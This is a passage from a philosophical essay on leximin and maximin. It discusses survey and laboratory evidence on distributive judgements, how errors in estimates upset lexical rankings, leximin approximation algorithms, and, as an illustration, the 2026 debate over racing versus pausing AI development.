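Support for maximin didn't change when the better-off man had to lose 5 milligrams instead of 2 for each milligram the worse-off man gained, but it fell by more than half when the loss rose to 11. Finite priority for the worse-off man can produce this pattern. Someone who values one milligram for him as much as eight for the better-off man will follow maximin in the first two versions and abandon it in the third. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected respondents to give up maximin altogether if Smith's yield fell further, but they didn't test this.

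Each respondent saw only one version, so the table compares different groups and cannot show whether anyone would change his mind. The last group is also small, and its 38 per cent is about 20 people. Those who rejected maximin did not all choose the largest total. In the third version, 27 per cent gave Smith all the avocados and split the grapefruit equally. Another 17 per cent gave each man six of each fruit, which leaves Jones with six avocados he cannot use. Smith gets about 55 milligrams less than if only the grapefruit were split, and Jones gains nothing. These respondents may have been judging shares of fruit rather than amounts of benefit.

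Responses depended as much on why the two men differed as on how much total benefit the maximin division sacrificed. In another version, Jones likes grapefruit and would pay up to a dollar a pound, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit. The numbers match those in the first vitamin problem, but only 28 per cent of 122 respondents chose the maximin division. When Smith's limit fell to 20 cents, only 6 per cent of 102 respondents chose it, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. Respondents were apparently less willing to make a large sacrifice to satisfy a taste than to meet a need.

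Even when the benefits met needs, people's choices did not depend only on how much each man benefited. In another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems, Jones needs one vitamin from the grapefruit and some of another from the avocados, while Smith needs only the second. The possible combinations of benefit to the two men are exactly those of the first problem, but 37 per cent of 110 respondents chose 800 each, compared with 82 per cent in the first. Leximin depends only on the levels of benefit, so it gives the same verdict in both problems.

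Most of these respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980. The question was attached to their entrance examination, and they had five minutes to answer it. Economists and graduate students in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the first version, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the strong support for maximin there.

### When more people pay

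The loss to others can also grow because more people bear it, as in Harsanyi's example of an expensive treatment that denies others a higher education. Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, asked respondents whether a sum of money should help a seriously disabled person or educate a highly intelligent child. With the money, the disabled person would learn some basic skills and no longer depend completely on others in parts of her daily life. Respondents then faced the same choice with two, three and four children. The disabled person is worse off than every child whichever option is chosen, so maximin and leximin both help her all four times. Because each respondent answered the whole series, the study can show how many children it takes for an individual to switch.

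Eight groups of economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, 591 people in all, answered the questions between 1989 and 1994. When the choice was between the disabled person and one child, 85 to 94 per cent of the students in each group favoured the disabled person. The share who favoured her all four times ranged from 42 to 72 per cent across the groups. Those who switched often explained that more people would receive help.

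The 67 students surveyed in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1997–98 answered very differently. About 66 per cent favoured the disabled person over one child, but only two students (3 per cent) kept doing so as more children were added. About a third switched as soon as there was a second child. Gaertner and Jungeilges suggest that the desire to catch up economically outweighed other considerations, and that Soviet society had shown little concern for disabled people. The Baltic students also read the questions in English, and about a fifth of them gave sequences of answers that are hard to interpret, such as favouring one child but then refusing to favour two, compared with at most 4 per cent in any Osnabrück group. Misunderstanding may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

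Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, followed the Osnabrück answers to 2003:

| Year | Students | Favoured the disabled person throughout | Switched to the children as their number grew | Favoured the children throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| 1990 | 93 | 58% | 32% | 9% |
| 1993 | 81 | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| 2002 | 80 | 40% | 46% | 13% |
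| 2003 | 99 | 32% | 52% | 12% |

In 2003, 86 per cent of students still put the disabled person ahead of a single child, compared with 92 per cent in 1989. The change was mainly that fewer students kept doing so as the number of children grew. The trend remained after Gaertner adjusted for age, sex, work experience, expected income and parents' occupation, although his models explain little of the variation between students. The decline was less steady than the table suggests. Gaertner left out the 1994 groups because he lacked their personal details, and about 61 per cent of those students never switched. He suggests that underfunded universities and Germany's disappointing results in international school tests may have led later students to value education more.

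Students who switch have rejected absolute priority, but those who never switch may not have accepted it, because the series stops at four children. Anyone who values the disabled person's gain at more than four times a child's will favour her throughout, even though that is a finite exchange rate. Her gain is also substantial, so the questionnaire doesn't test the cases that make leximin look worst, in which the gain is barely noticeable and thousands of people lose out.

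The same questionnaire included a choice between importing dialysis machines and importing expensive Bordeaux wine. Between 94 and 100 per cent of each Osnabrück group chose the machines however many groups of wine drinkers went without. Only 30 to 57 per cent did so when the alternative was vitamins, first for pregnant women and then also for small children, adolescents and manual workers. In both cases the kidney patients are the worst off whatever the country imports, and everyone else gains from the alternative. A respondent who considered only the order of positions would have no reason to answer the two cases differently. The obvious explanation is that going without vitamins is a larger loss than going without wine. If so, these students were using the cardinal information that the ordinal defence of leximin excludes.

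### Groups that choose before they know their income

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, put participants in an approximation of the original position, whereas questionnaire respondents judge other people's claims. Groups had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before anyone learned their own income. Rawls's argument suggests that they would agree on maximin.

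Groups were able to agree, but rarely on maximin. By far the most popular choice was to maximise average income subject to a floor, the kind of rule Hare had proposed. *Rawls Part III* (2003), a blog post and so a second-hand source, gives counts for 83 groups in experiments of this type. One group chose to maximise the lowest payoff, 10 chose to maximise the average, and the other 72 would accept a lower minimum in return for a higher average, but only up to a limit. The post also describes a study in which students in India gave up some average and maximum income to raise the minimum, though far less than Rawls's principle requires. When Polish researchers repeated the experiment with Polish students, most groups again agreed and chose the average with a floor.

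These results count against both Harsanyi's and Rawls's predictions of what people would choose without knowing their place. Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average, and only about one group in eight did so. Far fewer chose maximin, the rule Rawls predicted. But groups usually chose a floor, which shows that participants were unwilling to let the worst position fall without limit to raise the average.

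Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue in *Choosing Justice* (1992) that a varied group that must agree without knowing its members' positions comes closer to impartiality than a philosopher reasoning alone, who cannot fully set aside his own interests and background, so such experiments do more than record opinions. Their method is limited, however, because no laboratory can expose participants to the intolerable outcomes on which Rawls's case for maximin partly rests. A group that prefers a floor when income is at stake might be more cautious if it risked slavery or death.

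### Whether concern extends above the bottom

In the fruit problem and in Gaertner's series, the options differ at the lowest rank, so maximin and leximin give the same answer. These studies therefore do not show whether people accept the priority that leximin gives to the second-worst outcome.

Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, come closer to testing it. They asked participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to choose between two distributions of hypothetical income. Each covered at least seven people and roughly followed the US income distribution. Participants tended to choose the one that gave the bottom person more, as maximin requires, but they showed little regard for low incomes just above the bottom.

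That is awkward for leximin, because if people judged the earlier options X and Y in the same way, they would give little weight to Y's one-point lead at the second rank. But it isn't obvious that people are right to be indifferent to those just above the bottom. Someone who is nearly the poorest has almost as strong a claim as the poorest, and a defender of leximin could say that participants neglected this claim because the lowest number in a list is easy to notice.

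### From common judgements to a rule

Yaari and Bar-Hillel hold that theories of justice should be tested against people's moral judgements. They also accept that a theory may at some point stand despite conflicting with a judgement, and that people should then give up the judgement. A majority against a rule is therefore a reason to doubt it but not a refutation. A strict prioritarian can reply that respondents who abandon absolute priority are considering how many people are affected when they should be considering who has the strongest claim.

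The evidence gives mixed support to Harsanyi's appeal to common sense. When helping Smith required little sacrifice, 82 per cent of respondents chose maximin and only 2 per cent chose the largest total, so common sense was not utilitarian in that case. When helping him required a large sacrifice, most respondents abandoned maximin, but only 12 per cent chose the largest total. Harsanyi also thought it obvious that schooling for the gifted should come before a small benefit to a severely disabled person. Most of the Osnabrück students Gaertner surveyed in 1989 put the disabled person first, though the benefit in his case was larger than in Harsanyi's.

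Rawls's method requires people to compare their judgements with competing principles and be willing to revise either, which students are unlikely to do in five minutes at the end of an examination. Gaertner suggests that the Osnabrück answers may show one equilibrium around 1990 and another around 2002. But if agreement at a given time determined which rule was correct, the correct way to treat a disabled person would have changed in Osnabrück within 13 years. It is more plausible that student opinion changed and that at least one of the two groups was mistaken.

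None of these studies asked about a catastrophe that could kill everyone, or about a choice whose probabilities nobody can estimate. When respondents distinguished needs from tastes, and dialysis from wine, they were comparing the claims of different people. States of the world have no such claims. Someone who would help the disabled person however many children lost their schooling could therefore, without inconsistency, refuse to give up a great deal in every other state to make the second-worst outcome slightly better.

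## Whether a lexical ranking survives errors in the estimates

Yaari and Bar-Hillel told their respondents exactly how many milligrams Smith's body got from each fruit. But someone choosing between untried options has only estimates. Leximin depends on whether two outcomes are exactly equal, and the smallest error in an estimate can make equal outcomes look unequal.

### One error at one rank

When a rule adds up values, an error in one outcome changes the total by the size of that error. The outcomes of X (0, 10, 60, 100) add up to 170 and those of Y (0, 11, 15, 30) to 56. An error at the second rank alone would have to exceed 114 points to reverse that order, which is more than the length of the scale. Leximin ranks Y above X because Y is 1 point higher at the second rank, so an error of just over 1 point there can reverse its ranking. The estimates at that rank also determine whether leximin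 considers the third and fourth ranks, where X leads by 45 and 70.

Estimation errors do the most damage when the worst outcomes of two options are equally bad. If an analyst estimates each worst outcome separately on a continuous scale, the two estimates will almost never match, so leximin selects whichever option the errors happen to favour. More careful measurement does not help, because estimates that differ by a billionth still differ. Leximin then gives the same verdicts as maximin, because it never reaches the later comparisons that were meant to improve on maximin. The tie survives only if the analyst knows about it without measuring, for instance because both options can end in the same person's death, or if the analyst rounds the estimates. With rounding, the verdict depends on where the analyst sets the boundaries between bands.

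### The chance of a wrong order

Suppose two outcomes truly differ by d, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The difference between the two errors has variance s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The estimates come out in the wrong order when this difference outweighs d, which happens with probability

P = Φ(−d/(s√2)),

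where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| True difference d | Standard deviation s | d/(s√2) | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.41 | 8% |

The chance of ranking two outcomes in the wrong order depends only on the ratio of d, the true difference between them, to s, the standard error of each estimate. If d is 0, each option has a one-half chance of coming out ahead, however small s is. To bring the chance of a wrong order down to 5 per cent, s must be below about 0.43d. An analyst whose single estimates have a standard deviation of 10 would need to average about 540 independent estimates of each outcome to rank 10 and 11 correctly 95 per cent of the time.

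Estimates of two outcomes often have errors in common, which makes the order of the outcomes more reliable than either estimate. If the same model produces both estimates and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, most of the error cancels, and the chance in the first row falls from 47 to 24 per cent. Less of the error cancels when the outcomes arise in quite different ways, as they may in different states.

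The formula also assumes that the analyst knows which two outcomes to compare. Leximin sorts the estimates first, so it treats whichever of Y's three uncertain outcomes has the lowest estimate as Y's second-worst. When each estimate has an error of 10, the estimate for the 15 often falls below the estimate for the 11, and Y's estimated second-worst outcome is about 7 on average. X has no other outcome near its 10, so this bias counts almost entirely against Y.

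We can work out how often leximin selects Y if everyone knows that both worst outcomes are 0 and the other estimates have independent errors. The last column swaps the 10 and the 11, so that X is better at every rank above the worst:

| Rule and standard deviation | Y selected when it truly leads 11 to 10 | Y selected when it truly trails 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin, s = 1 | 76% | 24% |
| Leximin, s = 10 | 41% | 36% |
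| Average, s = 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

With s = 10, leximin's choice hardly depends on which option is really ahead at the deciding rank. The simple average selects X almost every time in both cases, because the errors would have to offset a gap of more than 28 points between the averages to change the choice.

### What a wrong order costs

If errors in the estimates reverse the order at the second rank, the chooser loses 1 point there. The effect at the higher ranks depends on which option the errors favour. If Y is truly better at the second rank but the errors favour X, he loses 1 point and gains 45 and 70 at the higher ranks. If X is truly better there but the errors favour Y, he loses 45 and 70 as well as the 1 point, and the average falls from 42.75 to 13.75.

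A defender of leximin can reply that only the lower rank counts, so the mistake should be measured by the 1 point and not the 70. By that measure errors do little harm, because they are frequent only when the gap is small, and then little is lost. The expected loss at the deciding rank is the gap d multiplied by the chance of a wrong order. It is 0.47 points in the first row of the earlier table and 1.6 in the last, and it never exceeds about 0.24s, whatever d is.

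The reply works for real gaps but not for true ties. Suppose X and Y both have a second-worst outcome of exactly 10. Leximin then ranks X higher because its third-worst outcome is 60 and Y's is 15. If an analyst estimates the two tens separately, leximin selects Y about half the time when s is small. Selecting Y loses 45 points at the third rank, which should have decided the ranking, so it is a large mistake by leximin's own ordering. More accurate estimates don't make this mistake rarer unless they are perfect.

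The reply also treats a loss of 1 point as slight, which a defender who relies on order alone cannot say.

Rules that give each option a score can limit the damage from errors in the estimates. With the average or maximin, if every estimate is within δ of the truth, so is every option's score, and the true score of the selected option is at most 2δ below the best. The same holds for the exponential score if we express it as the constant outcome that would be equally good. Leximin has no such guarantee, because no numerical score can represent its ranking when outcomes vary continuously.

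### Error probabilities under complete ignorance

A defender may instead object to the whole calculation. Maskin takes complete ignorance to mean that the chooser cannot satisfy the axioms of subjective probability, so a chooser who can state that two estimates have a 47 per cent chance of being in the wrong order is not in complete ignorance. And if each option leads to a definite outcome in every state, doubt about an outcome shows only that the analyst hasn't described the states in enough detail.

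The defender would then have to list each possible error as a separate state. Suppose every outcome except the shared 0 could be 5 points higher or lower than estimated. The lowest outcomes above 0 are then 5 for X and 6 for Y, so leximin still selects Y. If the analyst is a little less sure about Y and allows 7 points either way for Y, its lowest outcome above 0 is 4, and leximin selects X. The choice depends on how low the analyst thinks each outcome could go, which is often harder to judge than a central estimate.

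Maskin's framework offers another way to handle doubt about an estimate. In the first part of his article, an outcome may be a lottery with known probabilities. A chooser could therefore treat "flood damage, with this spread of error" as one outcome and value it by its expected utility, even if he has no idea how likely a flood is. But a defender of leximin can't easily do this, because Maskin sets the lotteries and their axioms aside before he derives leximin, which leaves no expected utility to use.

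The objection also confuses ignorance of an outcome's probability with ignorance of how accurate the estimates of its harm are. A surveyor may know from hundreds of past floods how far off his damage estimates tend to be, yet have no basis for estimating the chance of a flood in a valley he has never visited. If he has no record of past errors, nobody can put a figure such as 47 per cent on the chance that he has ranked two options in the wrong order. Even then, a lead of 1 point gives him little reason to rank one option above another if he knows his estimates could be wrong by 10.

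### What small errors do when computers search for leximin solutions

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when applying leximin to problems such as sharing network capacity. Their programs usually work one rank at a time. Each step only approximates the best attainable outcome at its rank, and the next step takes that approximation as a constraint.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, applied this to programs that learn from data to classify people. They wanted to minimise the error rate of the demographic group with the highest error, then the second-highest, then the third. Earlier work on such rankings had mostly treated the quantities as known, and they believed they were the first to study the rule where the quantities have to be estimated from data. They show the problem with two classifiers and three groups, where α is a very small number:

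| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each classifier half the time | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The exact rule requires the first classifier, because any use of the second raises the highest error above 0.5. The first classifier's error rates, from highest to lowest, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the first step slightly overestimates the lowest possible value of the highest error and allows 0.5 + α, the next step can use each classifier half the time. However small α is, this cuts the second-highest error from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the third-highest from 0 to 0.25.

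In this example the three error rates add up to almost the same total after the later change, so the change is not a loss overall. But the small error makes the exact answer a poor standard for judging approximate ones. A definition that accepts only solutions within α of the exact answer at every level would reject the even mixture, even though a negligible mistake at one step produced it.

*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) examines a different calculation, a common algorithm that raises everyone's share together until someone can gain no more, fixes that person's share, and continues with the others. If two people divide one unit, each should get 0.5. But if a small error makes the algorithm return 0.49, either person could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm fixes neither share and may never stop.

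How large the error in the answer can be depends on the set of options. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, call a set stable if the step-by-step method comes as close as required to the exact leximin solution once the tolerance at each step is small enough. They prove that a set is stable if it consists of all mixtures of finitely many options. The two classifiers above form such a set, but how small the tolerance must be depends on α, so nobody can choose a safe tolerance without knowing how narrow the gap is.

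On sets with curved boundaries, the leximin solution can be unstable however small the tolerance. In one of the paper's examples, the exact solution is (0, 0, 1), but the set also contains (−ε², ε/2, 3/4) for every small ε. With a tolerance of ε at each step, the method may return that second point. At ε = 0.01 it is (−0.0001, 0.005, 0.75), which is 0.0001 lower than the exact solution at the worst rank and 0.25 lower at the best. Making ε smaller shrinks the first loss, but the second stays at 0.25.

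Abernethy and colleagues also studied the exponential score as a substitute for the step-by-step method. With n outcomes, the two lowest ranks of the option it selects are never more than about ln(n)/a below those of leximin's choice, for any set of options. With four outcomes, that limit is 14 points at a = 0.1 and 1 point at a = 1.39. The third and later ranks can stay far below leximin's until a is much larger. The score therefore limits the shortfall in the ranks that matter most to a defender without testing for exact equality.

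### Definitions that tolerate error

It is hard to define an approximately best option under leximin. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which the exact solution is (1, 2, 3) and the allowed error is 10 per cent. One obvious definition accepts any option that reaches nine-tenths of each figure, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But if a worst outcome of 0.9 is acceptable, another option may yield (0.9, 1,000, 1,000), which is far better than (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). A second definition recalculates the best attainable figure at each rank after allowing for error at the ranks below. If that other option is available, this definition requires at least 900 at the second rank, and so rejects (1, 2, 3), the exact leximin solution.

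Under their own definition, one option beats another if it is better by more than the allowed error at some rank and at least as good at every lower rank. An option is acceptable if no other beats it. This generalises a definition in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022), which allows for an error of a fixed number of points but not a percentage. An exact leximin solution is always acceptable, and (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) is not acceptable when (0.9, 1,000, 1,000) is available.

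With an allowed error of 1 point, both X and Y are acceptable. Y's lead at the second rank is too small to beat X, and X cannot beat Y because it is worse at that rank. The definition therefore no longer requires choosing Y, but it gives no reason to choose X. A chooser who wants such a reason has to add another rule for picking among acceptable options, such as taking the one with the highest average.

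On this definition, errors don't build up from one level to the next. Hartman and colleagues prove that if each step of their algorithm reaches at least a share α of the best attainable value, the final answer is acceptable at a share of α²/(1 − α + α²), however many ranks there are. If each step reaches at least 90 per cent, for example, the guaranteed final share is about 89 per cent. If the error at each step is instead a fixed number of points, the final allowance is the same number.

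Abernethy and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction with the unstable example to the two papers' different measures of closeness. They measure how far the value at each rank falls below the exact solution. Hartman and colleagues count an answer as close if every option that is much better at some rank is worse at a lower one, even by a ten-thousandth. A defender of absolute priority can accept Hartman's test, but a critic has no reason to, because it lets a tiny advantage at a low rank excuse a loss of any size at a higher one, which is what the critic objected to.

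Henzinger and colleagues also wanted a definition that rejects choices based on insignificant gains. Their example compares (0, 1) with (0.01, 0.01). Leximin selects the second, although an error of 0.01 would make the first a plausible answer. They propose the version of the threshold rule that considers all the options at once and at each rank discards those more than a fixed margin below the best. With a margin of 0.05, this rule selects (0, 1).

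A margin has an edge, and noise can push an option over it. Henzinger and colleagues give a case that, with a margin of 0.05, looks like this:

| Option | True outcomes | Outcomes with a tiny error |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Second | (0.1005, 0.8) | (0.0995, 0.8) |
| Third | (0.15, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.2) |

On the true figures, all three options have worst outcomes within 0.05 of the best one, and the rule selects the second option because it offers 0.8 at the second rank. An error of 0.001, a fiftieth of the margin, puts the second option just outside it. The rule then discards that option and accepts options that offer 0.2 at the second rank. The pairwise definition also fails, because on the mistaken figures it accepts the first option, which is truly worse than the second at both ranks.

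Henzinger and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the margin rule. If no figure is wrong by more than δ, whatever the rule selects would also be acceptable on the true figures under some margins within 2δ of the stated one, which in the example means between 0.048 and 0.052. The choice may still change completely, but only where a slightly different margin would also have changed it.

They also tried a stricter test, which accepts an option only if any alternative that is significantly better at one rank is significantly worse at a lower one. An option that passes on noisy figures would be acceptable on the true ones, but there may be no option that passes. With a threshold of 1, the earlier options A (0, 30), B (1, 20) and C (2, 10) all fail, because each loses to another, as it did under the threshold rule.

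More recent work has not settled on one definition. *Fairly Wired* (2025), on dividing electricity, accepts an allocation if leximin ranks it at least as high as every alternative after scaling the alternative's figures down by a factor α. This test is easy to state and check, but more permissive than the pairwise test. With α = 0.9, it accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even when (0.9, 1,000, 1,000) is available, because 0.9 exceeds the scaled-down worst outcome of 0.81. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), on fair learning, defines its leximin refinement by exact maximisation at every step and uses it to choose between predictors with the same worst-case performance. The two-classifier example applies to this definition once a finite sample or an approximate calculation introduces an error.

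Benhamiche, Bouaachra and colleagues (2026), in *On the T-Adaptive Segment Routing Problem*, use leximin to route traffic through a telecommunications network during planned maintenance. They minimise the load on the busiest link, then on the second-busiest, and so on. They count leximin's lack of tuning parameters as an advantage over weighted sums. But the loads depend on traffic forecasts over periods ranging from days to weeks, and every definition that protects the ranking against forecasting errors adds a parameter for the size of the difference to ignore.

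An engineer whose only errors come from the calculation can set that parameter to a billionth, but someone who relies on forecasts has to match it to how wrong the forecasts may be. If two outcomes are truly equal and each estimate has a standard deviation of s, the first estimate will exceed the second by more than 2.3s only 5 per cent of the time. With s = 10, a chooser who wants that much assurance must ignore any lead of less than about 23 points on the scale from 0 to 100. He can still give absolute priority to the worse outcomes when the lead is larger than that, but Y's lead of 1 point over X is far too small to count.

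## Racing and pausing AI when the second-worst outcomes are close

Companies and governments are already deciding how fast to build AI systems more capable than people, but nobody has a record of forecasts about such systems that have been checked against what happened. Racing means building more capable AI as fast as possible, and pausing means halting or delaying that work by agreement or rule. If both could end in human extinction, their worst outcomes may tie, and leximin then compares their second-worst outcomes.

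### The dispute in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. But he also wants the industry to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him disclosing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks.

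OpenAI took a similarly mixed position on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may surpass them. It would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. In the same statement, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

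Others want to pause AI development. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safety rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

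Few people call what they recommend "racing", but critics use the word for what AI companies do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and leading others to do the same. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

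People on both sides see a risk of extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Sanders warns that such systems could escape human control.

A pause has dangers of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes the choice as between "different risky trajectories", because humanity also faces growing risks from technologies other than AI. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Signatories might run covert programmes, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Even someone who fears AI intensely may doubt that a limited delay removes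 the risk. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, reports that the AI researcher David Krueger thinks slowing down will not be enough to avoid disaster.

### The running example as a choice about AI

Suppose that racing is X (0, 10, 60, 100) and pausing is Y (0, 11, 15, 30). The descriptions below are an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

| Rank | Racing (X) | Pausing (Y) |
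|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0: extinction | 0: extinction |
| Second-worst | 10: people survive but permanently lose control to AI | 11: war over cheating, or a disorderly later race |
| Third-worst | 60: people keep control, but a few take most of the gains | 15: a harsh global regime enforces the pause |
| Best | 100: safe superintelligence soon, with cures for most diseases | 30: the pause becomes permanent and life goes on much as before |

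Leximin selects pausing because 11 exceeds 10. An advocate of pausing would object, fairly, that its best outcome should be rated far above 30, since a good pause would end in safe AI. But leximin would select pausing whether that rating were 20 or 95.

Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes only if the worst outcomes tie exactly. Extinction is the worst outcome of both racing and pausing, but its value can differ slightly between them. If a ten-year pause fails and everyone then dies, the people alive today have had up to ten more years of life. Anyone who counts those years must rate the worst outcome of pausing slightly above that of racing, perhaps at 0.2, and leximin then selects pausing without comparing the second-worst outcomes. If extinction after a pause comes through a long war, the added suffering might put it slightly below, and leximin then selects racing. Few people on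 either side would want the policy to depend on which of these two small adjustments is larger.

In a second set of invented estimates, the analyst thinks that people who lose control to AI might still live fairly well, so she rates racing's second-worst outcome at 11. She rates the war after a failed pause slightly worse, at 10. She thinks a race in which people keep control would probably leave a dangerously unstable world, rated 12, whereas a pause would usually lead to safe AI a little later, rated 80 or 95. Racing is now (0, 11, 12, 100) and pausing is (0, 10, 80, 95).

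| Rule | First set of estimates | Second set of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Pause | Race |
| Maximin | No preference | No preference |
| Simple average | Race (42.5 to 14) | Pause (46.25 to 30.75) |
| Best outcome only | Race | Race |

In the second set, following leximin means losing 68 points at the third rank to gain one at the second, although racing is also 5 points ahead at the top. Finite rank weights favor the same option as the average unless each rank weighs more than about 46 times as much as the next in the first set, or about 68 times as much in the second.

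The objection to leximin therefore supports neither policy. A critic who finds it absurd to pause for the sake of one point in the first set must also find it absurd to race for one point in the second. Swapping the labels in the first table would also make leximin recommend racing for the sake of one point, with the same numbers. The critic has shown that a one-point lead at the second rank is a bad reason to choose a policy, but there may still be good reasons to choose it.

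### Sunstein on maximin for AI

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers whether regulators should apply maximin to AI. Knightian uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. If no one does, maximin might justify strong precautions against the worst case.

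He sees serious problems with this, however, when eliminating the worst case would impose high costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain new risks. A pause that could end in extinction creates such a risk. Because it leaves the worst case possible, maximin cannot recommend it, and a cautious person who wants a rule of this kind has to turn to leximin's later comparisons.

Sunstein also gives an example much like the one-point lead. One option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein thinks we cannot judge that choice until we know what the differences mean. If 15 is much better than 10 and nobody much minds the step from −5 to −6, choosing the first is "hardly mandated". If that step is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

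The same question applies to the 10 and the 11. Survivors of a war might rebuild, whereas a permanent loss of control would never end. Someone who thinks this difference matters a great deal should not accept that the two outcomes are only one point apart. A more accurate scale might put loss of control at 10 and war at 40. If the later outcomes of pausing were higher still, pausing would be the better choice on almost any rule. The objection applies only if the second-worst outcomes are close, so a defender of pausing may do better to argue that the gap is larger than to defend leximin.

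Sunstein suggests that regulators ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by guarding against it. When two options have roughly equal downsides, he favours the one with an immeasurably better upside. In the first set of estimates, that option is racing. In the second set, the upsides of 100 and 95 are too close to decide between the options, and the large difference is between the middle outcomes, 12 and 80. A chooser who compares only the best and worst outcomes would miss it.

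Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. Whether this supports a pause depends on what counts as protection. Supporters of a pause would say that halting development is the protective measure. Amodei thinks well-built AI systems will likely be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, a long pause by careful companies could remove some of the protection.

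### Whether better options are available

Rawls's answer to the penny case was to pass some of the large gain on to the worst-off. The nearest equivalent for AI is to use some of the advantage of racing to make its bad outcomes less bad. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and control their systems, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

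Suppose that a slower and more careful programme yields (0, 12, 55, 90). At every rank above the worst, it does better than pausing did in the first set of estimates. Compared with racing, it gains 2 points at the second rank and loses 5 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Leximin selects it, and its average of 39.25 is only slightly below the 42.5 for racing, so leximin no longer requires an enormous sacrifice, as was also the case with Rawls's tax.

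Such an option may not exist. As Bostrom points out, nobody fully controls how fast AI develops. A company that slows down may fall behind. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, more than the US lead allows, so it probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, no single company, and perhaps no single country, can carry out the careful programme alone.

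More options would also mean more near-ties. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is adopting one of 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that 14 days, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Many waiting periods between these are possible, and two that differ by a day probably have nearly the same second-worst outcome. If their worst outcomes tie, leximin would choose between them on the kind of small difference that critics object to, although the outcomes at higher ranks would usually differ little too. The losses would be large only when a small difference in delay decides something big, such as whether China joins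 an agreement.

### Rawls's conditions when nothing is safe

Rawls's three conditions for using maximin do not fit a choice in which both options can end in extinction. The easiest condition to meet is that the probabilities are unknown. Irving estimates the risk at about 50 per cent, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and such wide disagreement among informed people is some evidence that nobody knows. But Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often at least set bounds, for instance by judging that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent. Anyone who accepts such bounds has information that leximin ignores.

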